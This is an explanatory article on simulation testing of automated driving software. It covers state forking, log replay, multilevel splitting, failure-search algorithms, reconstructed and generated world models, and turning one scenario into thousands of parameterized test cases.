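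According to *Recording and Replaying system*, an older CARLA manual, this arrangement is meant to let a user replay part of a run, change something in the environment, and watch how the traffic continues. It only partly solves the problem for Fadaie's engineer. A pedestrian halfway across the road at the fork would freeze in front of the car unless a script made them walk on. The engineer would also have trouble sending the other cars along their original courses, because CARLA's traffic manager lets testers set only a start and a destination for vehicles, as *Reproduction of Real-World Scenarios in CARLA* (2025) points out.

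Complete checkpoints are technically possible. Genesis' *Checkpoints and simulation state*, the manual of a robotics simulator, describes copies of a scene that continue exactly as the original does, and checkpoints that a user can resume on another machine. But in a driving test, the driving software usually runs as a separate program, which a checkpoint of the simulator does not include. For older versions of SUMO that cannot save their state, the SUMO manual suggests a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire contents the user can save at any time. If the driving software runs inside the same virtual machine, one snapshot can capture both programs. With hardware in the loop, the vehicle's computer is a separate device that the snapshot cannot capture, so the engineer has to repeat the run or use a warm-up.

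### Three uses of a fork

| Purpose | What the engineer changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Test a fix | The driving software | Saved world, seed |
| Ask a what-if question | One action | Saved world, software, seed |
| Explore other futures | The seed | Saved world, software |

**Testing a fix** from a saved state is quick, but the new software might never have got into that state. If it keeps a larger distance than the old version, the 9 m gap in the saved file may not occur when the new software drives the whole scenario, so a crash in the fork is weak evidence against it. Engineers also need a run from the beginning, which shows whether the fix has caused a new problem earlier in the drive.

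**A what-if question** can show when a crash became unavoidable. Suppose another car cuts in 12 m ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s, and the ego vehicle wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s². The simulator saves a state every 0.1 s, and from each one the engineer replaces the software's command with immediate braking at 6 m/s². At 0.5 s, the gap is 7.75 m and the closing speed is 9 m/s. Braking needs 9²/12 = 6.75 m, so the ego vehicle stops closing the gap in time. At 0.6 s, the gap is 6.84 m, but braking needs 7.05 m. The last chance to avoid the crash by braking was therefore between 0.5 s and 0.6 s. After that, unless the software swerved, it could only have changed the severity of the crash.

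*SimPT* (2026), a system for training robots, automates a similar search. It keeps the latest snapshot from each stage of a task. After a failure, it restores the snapshot from the furthest stage reached and lets an expert program try to finish the task from there. If the expert fails, *SimPT* goes back to an earlier stage, and finally to the start. *SimPT* uses the successful recoveries as training data, but a driving tester could use the same procedure to find the last state from which a competent driver would have escaped.

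The comparison is fair only if everything the changed action doesn't affect stays the same. This is difficult when all road users share one random generator. If the car behind reacts to the braking and draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one, and a cyclist on the other side of the junction may take a different route. SUMO's *Randomness* describes separate generators for separate aspects of the simulation, which limits this effect.

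**Exploring other futures** requires a new seed. In a deterministic simulation, a fork that keeps the same state, software, inputs and random numbers repeats the first run. Even when a tester supplies a new seed, it may not take effect. In Eclipse's *Load saved simulation state*, a SUMO user reports loading a state that included the random generators and supplying a new seed, which had no effect and produced no warning. The stored generators had overridden the seed. Jakob (2021) replied that the user could delete them from the file before loading it. A tester who overlooked this could run 100 forks with 100 seeds, get 100 passes, and not realize that all of them were the same run.

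Leaving the state of the random number generators out of the saved file is not enough to make every fork different. SUMO uses the default seed, 23423, unless the user chooses another, so forks that start as fresh processes without a new seed would probably differ from the original run but not from each other.

### Forking from a road log

Engineers can also start a fork from a recording of a real drive. Fadaie describes an example from Waymo in which a test car wrongly stopped for a pedestrian at a four-way stop. Waymo replayed the drive with newer software and displayed the original car as a dashed gray outline so that developers could compare the two.

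A road log contains less than a saved simulation. It has the sensor data and, at best, the software's messages, but not what the other drivers intended, so engineers have to reconstruct the scene and check the reconstruction. In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, Wagner rebuilds real test drives in simulation and compares the results with the road tests before varying the scenarios. Close agreement lends more credibility to small variations of a drive than to large ones.

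When a safety driver takes over, the developer wants to know whether the car would have crashed without the intervention. The log can't answer this because it records what happened after the driver braked. The developer therefore forks the run just before the takeover, after warming up the software on the logged sensor data. The fork has to use the software version that was in the car that day, since running a newer version can show only whether the problem still exists.

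The recorded road users then become a problem because they do not react when the ego vehicle departs from the log. Suppose that in the log, the ego vehicle and a car 15 m behind it drove at the same constant speed. In the fork, the software brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds and then holds its new speed. The ego vehicle is now 6 m/s slower than the car behind, and the gap has shrunk to 9 m. The recorded car hits it 1.5 s later, although almost any real driver would have slowed down.

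The error can also hide a crash. For example, another driver may have started to cut in, noticed the safety driver braking, and pulled back. In the fork, the software does not brake, but the other car still pulls back because it did so in the log. The run passes, and the takeover looks unnecessary.

In the braking example, the ego vehicle is 0.4 m from its logged position after half a second, 1.5 m after one second and 6 m after two. The log can therefore be used to check whether the software began to brake in time, but it becomes steadily less reliable for judging what happened next. Simulated drivers who react would avoid these errors if they reacted as people do.

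### DeFT: recovering the planner's exact inputs

Sometimes an engineer needs to reproduce only one component's decision. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's components run at their own pace and exchange messages over a shared channel. The planner is deterministic, but small timing differences between runs of the same scenario change which messages it processes together. In one scenario, the car sometimes turned left from a straight-only lane and hit another car, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

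DeFT records the messages during a full simulation and works out afterwards which ones the planner used for each decision. The planner's inputs are the route, the car's own position, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. A new prediction triggers the planner, so it must have collected its inputs after that prediction appeared and before it published its planned path. DeFT picks a random time in this interval and excludes all later messages. Of the remaining messages of each type, the planner most likely used the newest, but it may have used an older one because messages can arrive late. It never uses a message older than the one it used for its previous decision.

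DeFT then runs the planner alone on these inputs, in their original order, so that the planner's memory builds up as it did before. To check the replay, DeFT compares the new path with the recorded one. It squares the distance between the two paths at each matching point in time, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the sum. A result of zero means the paths are identical.

Huai and colleagues used eight existing test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which led to a collision on the first run. They then ran each scenario nine more times. Each rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 recurred in all nine, so 187 scenarios had unstable outcomes. If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about a third would have recurred in all nine reruns, instead of 72%. Most of the collisions were therefore stable, and a minority were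 very unstable.

DeFT reproduced the planned path that led to the collision every time in all 658 cases. Across the collision scenarios, it matched 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, while rerunning the full simulation matched an average of 1,116. On Autoware, another open-source driving system, at least three-quarters of DeFT's paths were identical to the originals.

Recording messages from the shared channel disturbs a run less than recording inside the planner. When the researchers tried recording inside the planner, it added 50 ms to a decision that normally took 220 ms, which changes the timing of the run the engineer wants to capture. DeFT postpones this work until the run is over.

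Reproducing a failure with DeFT took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the full simulation until the failure returned. This excludes the time DeFT needs to recover the inputs, and adding the average recovery time once reduces the saving to roughly 19% to 71% for the seven generators with published figures. Engineers who run the same test many times would come closer to the 44% to 78% range, since they recover the inputs only once.

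DeFT tests only the planner, so it cannot reveal that perception missed a pedestrian or that the brakes responded late. It also cannot show whether a repaired planner would have avoided the crash, because the planned path has no effect on the next input. It counts a test as failed only if the planner produces nearly the same faulty path again, so a modified planner that chose a different path into the same car would pass. Engineers can use DeFT to find the cause of a failure and confirm that the faulty decision is gone, but they still need a closed-loop run to check the new decision. DeFT cannot test software that uses a single neural network from camera to steering, because such software has no separate planner.

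### Multilevel splitting

Forks can also help estimate how often a rare failure occurs. In multilevel splitting, testers copy the runs that come closest to failure and continue each copy with new random numbers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Researchers have used it to study the risk of aircraft collisions, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

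The method needs a measure of danger with several levels. For a cut-in, these could be a smallest gap below 8 m, 5 m, 3 m and 1 m, and finally a collision. A run can reach a level only by passing the ones before it, so the probability of a collision is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(collision) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level 5 | level 4).

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. To estimate it, testers run 1,000 cut-ins with different seeds, and about 100 reach the first level. They save the state of each of these runs when it reaches that level. They then replace the other 900 runs with 900 forks from the saved states, each with a new seed. All 1,000 runs have now reached the first level, and about 100 of them reach the second. Repeating this up to the fifth level takes 1,000 full runs and four sets of 900 forks, or 4,600 runs, and the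 forks are shorter than full runs.

With ordinary random testing, 100,000 runs would produce one collision on average and none 37% of the time. Under ideal conditions, the 4,600 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 21%, and ordinary testing would need about 2.2 million runs to match that precision. Real results are less precise, because forks from the same run share a history and tend to resemble each other.

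Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied the method to a simulated driving system with tracking, prediction and control. The ego vehicle had to change lanes on a motorway to avoid an obstacle while another car cut into the lane it was moving into. The only randomness came from the lidar detector's errors, which they simulated with a statistical model fitted to real data. They started with 250 runs and, at each level, replaced the 25 safest with forks of the others. For comparison, they ran 100,000 ordinary simulations. The table gives the number of violations per 100,000 runs, with the spread over five repetitions.

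| Traffic rule | 100,000 ordinary runs | Splitting | 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 880 (±620) | 1,200 (±400) |
| No unnecessary braking | 200 | 150 (±210) | 0 |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 360 | 470 (±340) | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic in the lane to the left | 4.8 | 35 (±180) | 0 |

Splitting gave the right order of magnitude for the first three rules. For the rarest violation, its average was seven times too high and the spread was even larger, so the estimate is of little use. The reference value is also uncertain because it is based on only about five violations.

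The comparison with 250 ordinary runs favors splitting, because splitting simulated all the forks in addition to its 250 starting runs. Replacing 25 of 250 runs at each level means that the probability of getting from one level to the next is about 0.9, so a violation that occurs in 0.2% of runs needs about 59 levels and 1,475 forks. If all 1,725 runs had been ordinary ones, they would probably have found three or four violations, whereas the 250 found none. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their method is hard to compare with others on equal terms.

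The results also depended heavily on the number of runs replaced at each level. If that number was unsuitable, all the runs could end up with the same danger score, leaving no basis for choosing which to copy. Failures that come without warning cause a related problem. If a car drives normally until its software suddenly misses a pedestrian, no intermediate level separates the risky runs from the safe ones.

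Splitting by forking works only if the simulator can restore a complete state, including the driving software's memory. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses a version of splitting that works with simulators that cannot save their state. This version makes small random changes to the test cases that came closest to failure and accepts or rejects each change according to a statistical rule. However, testers have to run every changed test from the start.

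### Searches that return to earlier states

Testers who want to find a failure but don't need its probability can choose more freely which states to return to. Go-Explore, an algorithm known for its record scores on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, keeps a collection of the states it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, returns to it, and tries something new from there. This helps when a failure requires a long series of unlikely events and nothing along the way indicates progress.

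Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, used Go-Explore to search for collisions between a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The search program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. It returned to earlier situations by repeating all the actions that had led to them, so it did not need access to the simulator's state. Without that access, it distinguished situations only roughly, treating two moments as the same if they had the same step number and a similar last action, even if the pedestrian was in a different place.

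The researchers compared Go-Explore with two other search methods, deep reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search. When the methods received a reward for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car, all three found collisions, but Go-Explore did worst. Without that reward, and with the pedestrian starting farther from the road, reinforcement learning found no collisions. When the researchers also halved the time step, which doubled the number of decisions in a run, only Go-Explore found a collision within the 100 rounds allowed. Go-Explore is therefore most useful for long scenarios without a good measure of danger, where multilevel splitting does not work.

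The backward algorithm starts from a known failure. It trains a neural network to cause a collision from a point near the end of the failed run, where little can still go differently, and then moves the starting point back step by step. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) takes the known failure from a fast, simple simulator and continues the search in a slower, more realistic one. A saved state from one simulator may not fit the other, so the researchers repeat the simple simulator's actions in the realistic one. If the algorithm moves back five times in a row without finding a collision, it rejects the original failure as a product of the simple simulator.

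In four comparisons, this method took between 4.7% and 44.1% of the steps that a direct search needed in the more realistic simulator. It also took steps in the simple simulator, and in three of the four cases the combined total exceeded that of the direct search. The method therefore saves time only if the simple simulator is much faster, which can easily be the case. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of one of the direct searches would have taken more than four days.

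Both studies tested a simple formula for following other vehicles, with an added rule for pedestrians, so neither shows how well these searches work on complete driving software. Koren and colleagues also caution that a search starting from failures in a simple simulator can miss those that occur only in the realistic one. An estimate of the total failure rate based on such a search could be far too low.

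## How far recorded, scripted and learned simulations can be controlled

A fork or a search is useful only if the tester can set what happens around the ego vehicle, and simulators differ widely in how much of this they allow. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (Mütsch, Gremmelmaier et al., 2023) rates several types of simulator by how finely a user can adjust them. It rates log replay "none", abstract traffic simulations and 3D game engines "high", and simulators learned from driving data "low" to "medium". The main reason for these differences is how the simulators represent objects. A game engine stores a car's speed as a number that the tester can change, while a neural network may represent the car only as a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, with no separate number for its speed.

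Newer learned simulators offer more control because they also take an explicit description of the road and traffic as input. The table compares six approaches, though many real simulators combine more than one.

| Approach | What the tester sets | What the simulator fills in | How exactly it obeys | True state for judging the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The choice of recording | Nothing | Exactly, but nothing can change | Positions labeled in the log |
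| Object-level simulation | Road, positions, speeds, maneuvers | Motion between the set points | Exactly | Complete |
| Scripted game engine | The same, plus weather, light and sensors | Sensor data, vehicle physics | Exactly, within the limits of physics | Complete |
| Reactive traffic | Starting positions, driving style | Every driver's decisions | Start exactly, later events not at all | Complete |
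| Reconstructed scene | The recording, sometimes other cars' paths | Views from new positions | Well near the recorded path | Reconstructed positions and map |
| Generated world | First image, text, often road layout and traffic | Appearance and any unspecified motion | Approximately | Only what the tester specified |

### Recordings, object lists and game engines

Log replay gives the software real sensor data, including noise, which suits tests of perception and prediction. Some tools also paste artificial objects into the recorded images, such as a pedestrian on an empty crossing. But the replay is still open-loop, so braking for the pedestrian doesn't change the next image.

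Object-level simulation leaves out sensor data. It is fast because it renders no images, and testers can set every position exactly, but they have to add any perception errors they want to include. Waymo's early simulator, Carcraft, worked this way. According to Fadaie, Waymo had driven 5 billion simulated miles by the time of his survey, compared with 5 million on public roads.

Waymo now generates camera and lidar data too, but developers still use object-level simulation where perception doesn't matter. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes Boxworld, which General Motors uses to train software to make decisions such as when to merge. Boxworld reduces traffic to positions, speeds and road rules, and runs at 50,000 times real time, simulating 1,000 km of driving per second on one graphics processor.

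Game engines add sensor data while keeping exact control. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) connects CARLA to CarSim, a detailed simulator of tires and suspension. It runs every combination of five vehicles, four levels of road grip, three maneuvers, four speeds, 14 places and three sun angles, 10,080 configurations in all. CarSim updates the vehicle's motion 2,000 times a second and CARLA renders 30 images a second, so each image comes with an exactly known position, speed and tilt. If two runs differ only in road grip, the tester knows that grip caused any difference in stopping distance.

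Simulated physics can still prevent a vehicle from following its script. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at no more than about 2.9 m/s², even if the script specifies 6 m/s². The larger drawback of game engines is the manual work they require. Mütsch and colleagues note that artists and specialists build most of the worlds and objects by hand, which limits their variety.

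### Scripted and reactive road users

A script that triggers actions at fixed times can fail to produce the intended encounter. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 28 m/s, and another car is 60 m ahead in the next lane at 20 m/s. The gap closes at 8 m/s, so a lane change scripted for six seconds later produces a cut-in at 12 m. If the driving software slows the ego vehicle to 26 m/s at the start, the gap after six seconds is 24 m and the cut-in is harmless.

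A trigger solves part of this problem by starting an action when a condition is met instead of at a fixed time. If the trigger is a gap of 12 m, the slower ego vehicle meets the cut-in after eight seconds, but at a closing speed of 6 m/s. The script can restore the intended 8 m/s by keeping the other car 8 m/s slower than the ego vehicle until the lane change. The trigger also has to allow for the time the maneuver takes. If the other car's tire crosses the marking one second after it begins to steer, the trigger has to fire at 20 m to produce a gap of 12 m at the crossing.

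The other car may now behave in a way no driver would. For example, if the software slows to 12 m/s, the script makes the other car drive at 4 m/s on a motorway. The tester can prevent this by limiting the other car to speeds between 17 and 23 m/s and braking of up to 3 m/s², and can mark a run as invalid if the cut-in can't happen within these limits. The results still need to include invalid runs, because cautious software may avoid the encounter in half of all runs, and reporting only the other half makes the software look more dangerous than it is.

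A reactive traffic model computes each driver's actions from the surrounding traffic, and a typical rule allows a lane change only if the car behind won't have to brake too hard. Suppose the ego vehicle has a reaction time of 0.5 s and is closing at 8 m/s. A car that cuts in 12 m ahead forces it to brake at 4 m/s². If the rule permits only 3 m/s², the simulated driver waits for a gap of at least 14.67 m. The ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², which is enough to avoid a collision at any gap above 9.33 m, so the simulation never produces the demanding but survivable cut-ins between 9.33 m and 14.67 m.

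Testers can restore close cut-ins by making the simulated driver more reckless. If the lane-change rule permits braking of 6 m/s², the smallest accepted gap falls to 9.33 m. The driver still reacts to traffic, but the tester has to wait for a suitable gap to arise. Testers can create the cut-in more directly by scripting the other car until it has crossed the lane marking, then handing it over to the reactive model so that it can speed up if the ego vehicle comes too close. The car behind the ego vehicle can be reactive throughout, because it only needs to respond to braking.

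GM combines several of these methods. According to *GM's path to full autonomy* (Ali, 2025), the company's engineers replay real events, modify them or design new ones, and simulate how drivers and pedestrians react to the automated vehicle. In one test, they added fog to a real encounter with a motorcyclist approaching from behind between lanes. GM runs millions of such simulations a day, totaling more than 10,000 times the average American's daily driving time.

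### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Reconstruction gives testers realistic images without requiring them to build a virtual world by hand. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene. Its default renderer, NuRec, uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft-edged colored blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The renderer can then show the scene from positions the recording car never occupied.

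AlpaSim keeps the geometry separate from the images. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it uses a ground surface and a map to check for collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route. A blurred image may mislead the driving software, but it doesn't directly change the positions used in these checks.

In 2026, NVIDIA and two research partners held a public competition in AlpaSim. Entries had to fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every 0.1 s. The organizers tested them on thousands of private scenes. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by KE:SAI, one of the partners, presents closed-loop testing as a step beyond NAVSIM, an earlier benchmark in which the software plans once and gets no feedback.

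Other road users, however, followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so the simulation was closed-loop only for the ego vehicle's camera view. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected the team's entry, which came third in the track that used NVIDIA's own driving data. The team tried making its car stop exactly where the human driver had stopped, and for as long. This brought no measurable improvement, partly because the scoring did not account for traffic lights. Also, if the car stopped on time but set off late, the recorded car behind ran into it.

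The timing of their remaining collisions points to the same problem. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of the front collisions that their car caused, and in 31 of these the car was ahead of the human, typically by about two seconds, or 20 m at 10 m/s. A real driver might have waited for a car already in the junction, but the recorded driver had found the junction empty and drove on. This does not explain every collision, since seven of the twelve in right turns were with stationary vehicles.

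The competition also gave a drive a score of zero if the car moved 4 m or more sideways out of its route corridor. Motorway lanes are about 3.5 m wide, so the limit leaves room to swerve into the next lane but not much farther. Even this simple rule was hard to implement. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that the organizers had to correct false corridor violations in October and re-evaluate existing results. In an earlier version, some scenes produced violations even when the car followed the human driver's path. Replaying that path is an easy way to find such faults before testing any software.

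The images get worse away from the recorded path, because the cameras never saw what lies behind a parked van or around a corner. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares NuRec with OmniDreams, NVIDIA's generative simulator. The researchers recorded the paths that driving software took in closed loop, rendered each path with both simulators, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the original path. They measured realism by the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of visual features in generated and real videos and is lower when the two are more alike. The simulators performed similarly near the original path, but farther away NuRec's FVD rose steeply while OmniDreams' FVD stayed much more stable.

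This comparison favors generated images for large detours, but FVD measures only whether a video looks like real driving. A generative model can put a convincing hedge where there is a side street. The comparison also doesn't establish at what distance a reconstruction stops being a valid test. That distance probably depends on the scene and on how sensitive the software is to visual errors. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study of splat-based simulation, found small differences in open loop but prediction errors that grew considerably in closed loop. Image faults and the software's accumulating mistakes could both contribute.

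### Worlds generated by learned models

A world model is a neural network that generates the next images from earlier ones and from control signals. The world model OmniDreams takes a first camera image, text describing conditions such as weather, and a simple drawing of the lanes and road users, with each vehicle as a box. The simulator AlpaSim computes the positions of the boxes, and the network generates everything else, including a pedestrian's leg movements and the windshield wipers. AlpaSim therefore still has the intended position of every specified vehicle.

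But OmniDreams generates video in blocks, and AlpaSim has to fix all movements before each block begins. In NVIDIA's four-camera tests, a block lasted 533 ms, so the driving software could change the ego vehicle's motion only about twice a second. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a car that cuts in at the start of a block gets 4.3 m closer before the ego vehicle can respond. The cut-in at 12 m is only 2.67 m above the survivable limit, so the delay could cause a crash that the same software would avoid on the road.

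The strongest argument for world models is that they can show events no test car has recorded. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, to produce camera and lidar data for its vehicles. Engineers control the model through driving inputs, the layout of the road and traffic, and text. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a driver going the wrong way. Waymo also uses the model to check whether its car could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. The announcement includes videos but gives no measurements of how closely they follow these inputs.

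Other developers offer similar controls. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists controls for the number and type of lanes, the weather, and the position, orientation and size of each road user. GM World accepts text and boxes, and can modify an existing scene by adding a car that cuts in. Snyder reports that GM World has generated snowy scenes without any snow in its training images, but this is no evidence that it can simulate how cars slide on snow. Snyder considers it an open question how far such models can create meaningful safety-critical cases.

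Starting from a real recording can limit invented content. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes tests that begin with a recorded stretch before a known failure, which gives the software time to perceive the situation, and then continue with generated images. The method resembles a fork from a road log, except that the network also generates the new views.

Generated traffic can also be either scripted or reactive. The original OmniDreams takes the other vehicles' movements from a log. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) instead trains a network to generate a camera video with a matching view from above, and to predict how the other vehicles move. In the paper's examples, a car slows down after the ego vehicle cuts in front of it. But with the same first image, road and ego path, one random seed led to a collision and another did not, so a tester can't simply request a particular collision course.

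To judge the reactions, 25 people compared pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from a version of OmniDreams that also had to predict traffic. In 375 comparisons, they found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in OmniDreams 24% of the time. They noted a missing reaction in 11% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 19% for OmniDreams. The missing-reaction rates are probably too low, because viewers listed faults only for the video they liked less. Reactions that look realistic may also differ from what drivers would really do.

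### How closely generated scenes follow their controls

A network can ignore its control signals and still produce a convincing video. Developers check for this by estimating the camera's path from the generated video and comparing it with the requested path, as *CausalDrive* (2026) does. Seo and colleagues measured the average distance between the two at matching times, using two sets of real drives:

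| World model | Error on PhysicalAI-AV | Error on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9.65 m | 6.65 m |
| UniFuture | 10.33 m | 4.28 m |
| GEM | 6.59 m | 5.55 m |
| DrivingDojo | 9.87 m | 3.81 m |
| OmniDreams variant | 5.88 m | 5.38 m |
| BirdDreams | 3.83 m | 3.42 m |

Even the best result is an error of about a lane's width. The measure includes errors along the road, so the car was not necessarily in the wrong lane. At 20 m/s, for example, a car that is 0.19 s late is 3.8 m from where it should be. Some of the error may come from the program that estimates the path. Still, an error of several meters is far too large for a cut-in test where 35 cm can change the verdict. A simulator such as AlpaSim avoids part of the problem by computing positions separately from the images, but the driving software still reacts to the images.

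Requests about traffic and weather need other checks. *MAD* (2026) measures how much the bounding box requested for a vehicle overlaps the one a detector finds in the video. *M4World* (2026) has an AI model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scene is sunny.

NVIDIA ran standard detection programs on OmniDreams videos and compared the results with the requested layout. Lane detection scored 0.83 and vehicle detection 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The published comparison has no scores for real video, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from the detectors. The comparison does show that realism and control are different properties, because a faster method of producing the final images raised the FVD from 24.8 to 45.4 (lower is more realistic) but reduced the lane score only from 0.83 to 0.81.

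A video can also show a vehicle following the right path with impossible physics. Wang and colleagues tested 12 video world models against their CarSim data. On the vehicle's path, ten models came within 20% of the score for real simulator footage. On dynamics, which covers whether the motion respects the available grip and changes correctly with road conditions, none reached 92% of the footage's score. An emergency stop can look smooth and still be several meters too short. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that no tested model was good at everything and that those with the best textures often violated physics.

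Collisions are harder to detect when an object exists only in the images. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams that can animate an unusual object, such as an animal, after a tester adds it to the first image. The object has no bounding box, so a check that relies on boxes can't detect a collision with it. The tester would have to add a box by hand or estimate the object's position from the video.

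Errors also build up because the network generates each block from its own earlier output. NVIDIA split 20-second videos into four five-second parts and measured how far each differed from real footage using FVD. The score rose from 95.5 in the first part to 151.0, 202.5 and finally 268.4. With an earlier training method, it reached 409.2. NVIDIA says that quality remains decent even after minutes, but given these figures, a test should probably place its critical event early, because a failure near the end may be due to the deteriorating images.

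Generating video takes a lot of computation. The single-camera version of OmniDreams produces 68 images a second on one NVIDIA GB300 processor. At 30 images per second of driving, it would take almost nine hours to render a 20-second version of each of the 3,640 cut-ins. Boxworld could simulate the same amount of driving, without images, in about a second and a half.

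## Turning one scenario into thousands

In Fadaie's example of parameterization, a Waymo car turns left at a five-lane intersection in Mesa, Arizona, and has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. If it turns too early, it endangers the oncoming cars, and if it turns too late, it frustrates the drivers behind. Waymo varies the traffic speeds and light timings, a process it calls fuzzing.

Small changes in a scenario can reverse the right decision. Suppose the turn takes 5 s and two oncoming cars are 80 m apart. If they are traveling at 15 m/s, the gap lasts 5.3 s and the autonomous vehicle can just complete the turn, but at 17 m/s the gap lasts only 4.7 s and the vehicle should wait. A replay of one recorded drive tests only one of these decisions, whereas runs at many speeds show the speed at which the software switches from turning to waiting.

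Waymo also adds pedestrians, motorcycles riding between lanes and joggers zigzagging across the street. Each addition creates a new logical scenario with more parameters to vary, such as a jogger's starting point, speed and path.

### From a sentence to a batch of runs

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) starts from a sentence about a car that follows a truck around a motorway curve. Engineers describe the curve by its radius, the lane by its width, and each vehicle by its position along the lane. They translate "follows" into a condition that the truck is farther along the lane than the car. They then add ranges for these quantities to complete the logical scenario. Any set of values within those ranges that meets the condition gives a concrete scenario.

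*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) represents a logical scenario as a function L: X → C, where X is the space of parameter values and C is the set of concrete scenarios. In the cut-in example, a point in X might be a gap of 12 m, a closing speed of 8 m/s and a lane change lasting 3 s. Generating thousands of such points usually takes seconds.

Language models can now do part of the translation. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that converts a crash report into Scenic, a programming language for scenarios with random elements. It then generates thousands of variations in surroundings, behavior and timing that remain consistent with the original crash. Earlier attempts with language models often produced syntax errors or contradictions. Software can detect many of these errors in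 a formal language, but an engineer still has to check that the ranges of values are sensible, such as the range of speeds for a car when the report doesn't mention how fast it was going.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when testers add the expected behavior. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), sets out a procedure for this step. A test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results, among other things. The standard applies to systems that do all the driving under at least some conditions (Level 3 and above). It also includes criteria for deciding which scenarios matter most, such as frequency, criticality and complexity.

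The expected result can change within a batch. In 570 of the 3,640 cut-ins from the earlier example, even instant braking at 6 m/s² would not prevent a collision, so the program that generates the inputs should also calculate the expected result for each point.

The runs are independent, so a simulator can do them in parallel. Fadaie's requirements include being able to send each scenario to any computer in a network and combine the results. At five minutes per run, the 3,640 cut-ins take almost 13 days on one machine and just over three hours on 100. Fadaie reports that Waymo had as many as 25,000 virtual cars driving up to 8 million miles a day, or 320 miles per car.

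*ViSTA* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller version of this process. Testers can enter any maneuver parameter as a distribution, and the software draws values from it and saves each scenario as a file. A script runs the files in sequence and writes the positions and speeds at every step to a table. Other scripts use the table to calculate measures such as time to collision. A run fails if the car doesn't reach its destination in time, so a car can't pass by staying still to avoid collisions.

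The combined results also need an entry for every job that ended without a verdict. If 40 of 1,000 jobs crash because heavy traffic uses up the computer's memory, a summary of the other 960 omits the busiest scenarios.

### Choosing the parameters

A few parameters cannot fully describe how a real car changes lanes, and the choice of parameters can affect the test result. De Gelder and Op den Camp measured this effect using 362 recorded cut-ins, each simulated at ten starting distances. They ran every case twice, once with the other car's recorded motion and once with a simplified motion based on a few parameters. They used four models of an attentive driver, one at a time, to control the ego vehicle.

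The parameters in UN Regulation No. 157 describe the other car as moving forward at a constant speed and sideways at a constant rate. Adding a constant acceleration brought the pass/fail results closer to those from the recorded motion. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made the results less accurate, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed tests that it would otherwise have passed. In simulations of a braking car ahead, the regulation's parameters mostly caused the opposite error, in which the ego vehicle passed tests that it failed with the recorded motion. This error is more dangerous because it hides weaknesses.

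For cut-ins, four or five parameters derived from the recordings generally worked best. The researchers obtained them by singular value decomposition, which finds a few typical curves and describes each recorded maneuver as a weighted sum of them. The weights become the parameters, but they have no obvious physical meaning, so an engineer can't easily judge whether a value is plausible. No set of parameters was best for every driver model and pass criterion. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice. They also accept that a simpler description may sometimes be preferable, since every extra parameter makes the parameter space harder to cover.

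### Ranges, distributions and impossible combinations

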